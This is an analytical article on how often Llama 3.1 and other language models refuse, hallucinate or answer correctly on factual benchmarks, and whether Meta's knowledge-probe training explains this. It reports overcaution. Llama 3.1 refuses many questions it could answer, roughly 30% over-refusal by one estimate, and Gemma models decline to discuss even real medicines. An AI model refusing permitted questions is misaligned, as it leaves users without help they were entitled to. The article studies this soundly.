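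Comparing the two 70B models gives a rough idea of how often Llama 3.1 refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Llama 3.3 is widely assumed to be the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 70B with different post-training. In every 100 questions, Llama 3.3 attempted 32 more than Llama 3.1, and got about 10 more right and 22 more wrong. If Llama 3.1 refused the extra questions, about 30% of those refusals were over-refusals. Llama 3.1 was right on 63% of the questions it attempted, so it was at least refusing the harder ones. If a right answer scores 1 point and a refusal scores 0, Llama 3.1's behaviour is better when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.44 points.

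Llama 3.1 models also refused more often when the subject was obscure. The 405B model's error rate among attempted questions stayed fairly level from the hardest pages to the easiest, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet erred more often on the hardest. One would hope for a level error rate from a model that answers only when it is likely enough to be right.

### Longer answers and things that do not exist

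Llama 3.1 405B does less well when a question needs a paragraph-long answer. In the LongWiki test, Bang and colleagues split each response into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia. The average share of unsupported claims per response was 43% for the 405B model, 46% for the 70B model and 55% for the 8B model, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 35% for Claude 3 Haiku. The three Llama 3.1 models refused only 9%, 13% and 23% of the requests, partly because the test leaves out the most obscure pages.

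As Meta describes it, the probe produces either an answer or a refusal for each question. Such data contains no examples of long answers that leave out only the details the model is unsure of, such as dates, which may explain why the 405B model loses its lead here.

Summarising documents is another useful comparison because the knowledge probe shouldn't help with it. On a public leaderboard that Bang and colleagues cite, 3.9% of Llama 3.1 405B's summaries were inconsistent with the source in December 2024, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 405B model's low error rate on PreciseWikiQA therefore doesn't seem to come from being more careful than GPT-4o in general.

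The third new test in *HalluLens* consists of questions about things that don't exist. For one part, Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For the other, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and confirmed with a web search that none of those names was in use. The table shows how often each model responded as if the thing were real.

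| Model | Mixed names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |

The 405B model did best on both parts. It had helped invent the names for the second part, which might have given it an advantage there, but no model helped make the mixed names in the first.

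If the probe caused these results, the refusals it taught carried over to a kind of question that its data doesn't contain. The 70B model's results are harder to explain, because it accepted twice as many mixed names as the 8B model. A made-up species might seem more plausible to a model that knows more biology, but then the 405B model should have done even worse than the 70B model.

Some refusals in this test may also be unrelated to what the model knows. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss the non-existent medicines, but they decline to discuss real ones too.

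### The same model can refuse 2% or 83% of questions

Llama 3.1 8B refused far fewer questions on TriviaQA and Natural Questions than the PreciseWikiQA results might suggest. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it got 69.3% of all TriviaQA questions right and 28.8% wrong, which leaves about 2% for refusals. On Natural Questions, it got 51.7% right and 45.3% wrong and refused about 3%.

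The model refused fewer questions on TriviaQA partly because they are easier and it knew more of the answers. But it must also have been much more willing to guess, because it gave about 15 wrong answers for every refusal on TriviaQA, while on PreciseWikiQA it refused about ten questions for every wrong answer.

The prompt may explain some of this. An instruction to give only a short answer, for example, leaves little room for "I don't know". The model may also have learned to refuse a certain type of question. PreciseWikiQA's questions come from passages of text, as the knowledge probe's do, and often ask about minor details, while TriviaQA's are quiz questions. Zhu and colleagues found that refusal training on one dataset could lose its benefit on another, and something similar may have happened here. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama 3.1.

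The 70B model's refusal rate also varies. On SimpleQA, the model refused 44% of questions in the ConfQA experiments when it had no instruction about confidence. It refused 84% in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, whose prompts offer "unanswered" as a possible response. A refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt and the questions as well as the model.

### Whether the refusals fall on the right questions

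*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes the Refusal Index, a measure that depends much less on how often a model refuses. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong if forced to answer. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals have no relation to its errors.

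A single run doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers add the second pass, in which the model has to answer everything it refused. This puts each question into one of four groups, according to whether the model refused it and whether its answer was right. The researchers assume that the tendency to refuse and the difficulty of the question follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the sizes of the four groups and convert it:

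Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

The two invented models each refuse 50 of 100 questions. The index is 0 for the one that refuses at random and about 0.82 for the one that mostly refuses questions it would get wrong.

On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 70B has an index of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.47), the sixth highest among the 16 models and settings tested. It refused 84% of the questions, got 3% right, and was wrong on 79% of those it attempted. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about as often (85%) but was wrong on only 42% of the questions it attempted, and has an index of 0.52. GPT-4.1 refused just 6% and has an index of 0.28, so its few refusals were not especially well placed either.

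On PreciseWikiQA, the 70B model's index is 0.52. Qwen 2.5 72B scores 0.54, Mistral Large 0.50, Qwen3 32B 0.48 and Gemma 3 12B 0.36. In *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 refuses far more often than most open models, but when a prompt invites every model to refuse, the 70B version is about as good at choosing which questions to refuse as other models of its size. If the knowledge probe had made Llama 3.1 unusually good at telling which questions it can answer, we would expect the 70B model to score clearly higher than the others. The 405B model may do so, but the researchers didn't test it.

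They also tested questions that come with a document. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest index of five models (0.70) when the document contains false statements, and the lowest (0.17) when two documents contradict each other. The knowledge probe asks its questions without any document, so neither result is good evidence about the probe.

### Wrong answers the model is sure of

Some errors are harder to turn into refusals than others. Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers on the same dataset. When they measured confidence by the probability Llama 3.1 8B gave its answer, about a quarter of its errors on TriviaQA, or 7.3% of all its answers, were delusions. When they instead prompted the model to rate its confidence, between 62% and 69% of its errors were delusions, because its ratings tended to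 be high for wrong answers too.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" in place of its wrong answers, as in the knowledge probe. The fine-tuned model refused more often on questions that had led to ordinary errors than on those that had led to delusions, whatever the share of refusals in the training data. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' results for associated errors, although the two groups defined their hard cases differently. Meta had already post-trained Llama 3.1 8B before Xu and colleagues tested it, so the delusions are errors that remained after that training.

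Giving the model 20 relevant passages before it answered worked much better. Wrong answers fell from 28.8% of all questions to 9.5%, and delusions fell by nearly as large a proportion as other errors.

Xu and colleagues also studied what causes delusions, using questions about fictional entities so that the model's earlier knowledge couldn't affect the results. When they added wrong answers to the training data, the model formed more delusions if the wrong answers to a question agreed with each other than if they were scattered. Delusions also appeared when all the training data was correct. For each of these delusions, the training data contained an average of 27 examples with a similar question and the same answer as the delusion. Removing such examples reduced delusions from 0.7% of answers to 0.1%. The model had apparently learned an answer that was right for many similar questions and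 applied it to one where it was wrong.

### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's research lab FAIR, tests a broader ability, using more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets. The questions a model should decline include those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or leave out essential information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Pointing out the missing weight counts as abstaining.

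The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstains when it should. It doesn't count wrong answers to ordinary questions, so it isn't comparable with the error rates above. Llama 3.1 8B also served as the judge, and was right on only 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Average recall was almost the same for the 8B, 70B and 405B models, whereas their refusal rates on PreciseWikiQA ranged from 52% to 83%. Most questions in *AbstentionBench* can't be answered however much a model knows, so a larger model has no obvious advantage. The knowledge probe probably wouldn't help much either, because every sound question it contains has an answer in the snippet, and recognising an obscure fact does little to help a model notice that a user left out necessary information, such as the dog's weight.

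Later training can also make models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, one of them made from Llama 3.3 70B, with their versions from before that training. Recall was 24% lower on average after the training. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer.

### Beside newer models

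In November 2025, when Llama 3.1 405B was more than a year old, it had a higher overall score on *AA-Omniscience* than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, two much newer models that are better at most other tasks. The test covers professional subjects such as law and health, and the overall score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Jackson and colleagues place the 405B model in a group with lower knowledge and higher reliability, along with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

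"Reliability" here is relative, because Jackson and colleagues' hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't get fully right. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than its 16 right ones. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right and had a rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

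The test may also slightly favour older models. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many leading developers and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. If they dropped questions that those models answered easily, an older model not used in the selection would look better by comparison.

The newest models in these published results date from 2025, so the results don't show where Llama 3.1 ranks in 2026. It has certainly fallen behind on knowledge. It is less clear that it has fallen behind on refusing when it should, since Kalai and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still answered too many SimpleQA questions, even when the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake.

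### What can be credited to the knowledge probe

Llama 3.1's behaviour in *HalluLens* is roughly what one would expect if the probe had worked. The models refuse often, especially on obscure subjects, and the 405B model is usually right when it answers. But other training could have had the same effect. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, which came out before Meta published the procedure, refused about as often as the larger Llama 3.1 models. Anthropic may have used a similar method, or its annotators' preferences may have led to the same result. Meta's annotators could also have taught Llama 3.1 to be cautious.

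If Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share a pretrained model, the drop in refusals from the first to the second shows how much post-training can matter, but not which part of post-training caused it. Meta may have left out the probe's data for Llama 3.3, or kept it and changed something else that made the model more willing to answer.

The 8B model's results don't establish that Meta probed each size separately. If all sizes shared examples based on the 405B model's knowledge, some examples would include answers that the 8B model doesn't know. But on questions as hard as PreciseWikiQA's, the 405B model would itself be wrong so often that most of the shared examples could still be refusals.

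The Tülu 3 models offer a partial control, because other developers trained them from Llama 3.1's base models (the versions before any post-training) with public data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training also increased abstention recall overall compared with the 8B base model, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning, reduced recall, but the overall increase means Llama 3.1 could have learned to decline some questions without Meta's data. However, the questions in *AbstentionBench* are mostly unanswerable rather than obscure, and Huang and colleagues' results with Tülu 3 examples on SimpleQA suggest the opposite.

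Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for the effects of post-training inside the model. They compared the 8B base model with Meta's instruct version and with a Tülu 3 version whose only post-training was SFT. For each model, they averaged the internal activations for true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and for false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activation space that separates what it treats as true from what it treats as false.

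The direction was nearly the same in all three models. When applied to the instruct model, a classifier built from the base model's direction sorted 81% to 99% of statements correctly, depending on the subject. It was at most about 2 points worse than a classifier built from the instruct model. The places in the network that store these facts also hardly changed. Any internal distinction the instruct model makes between true and false simple statements therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining.

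Post-training left the signal for truth in place but changed the mechanism for safety refusals. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all the harmless test prompts, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

Refusals for lack of knowledge may work in a similar way: post-training may connect a signal the model already has to the words "I don't know". This would fit Karpathy's explanation of why the procedure works, but Du and colleagues didn't study such refusals. Judging a short statement is also easier than predicting whether one can recall an answer, and Cheang and colleagues found that internal activations were a poor guide to truth when the model had a strong link to the wrong answer. The comparison also can't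 separate the probe's effect from that of the rest of Meta's post-training, since the instruct model went through all of it.

An outside group could test the probe more directly by training two copies of a Llama 3.1 base model on the same public post-training data, adding examples made with the six steps to only one of them, and measuring refusals, wrong answers and over-refusal in both. That would show what the probe's data adds to a public recipe, although the effect in Meta's own data mix could be larger or smaller.
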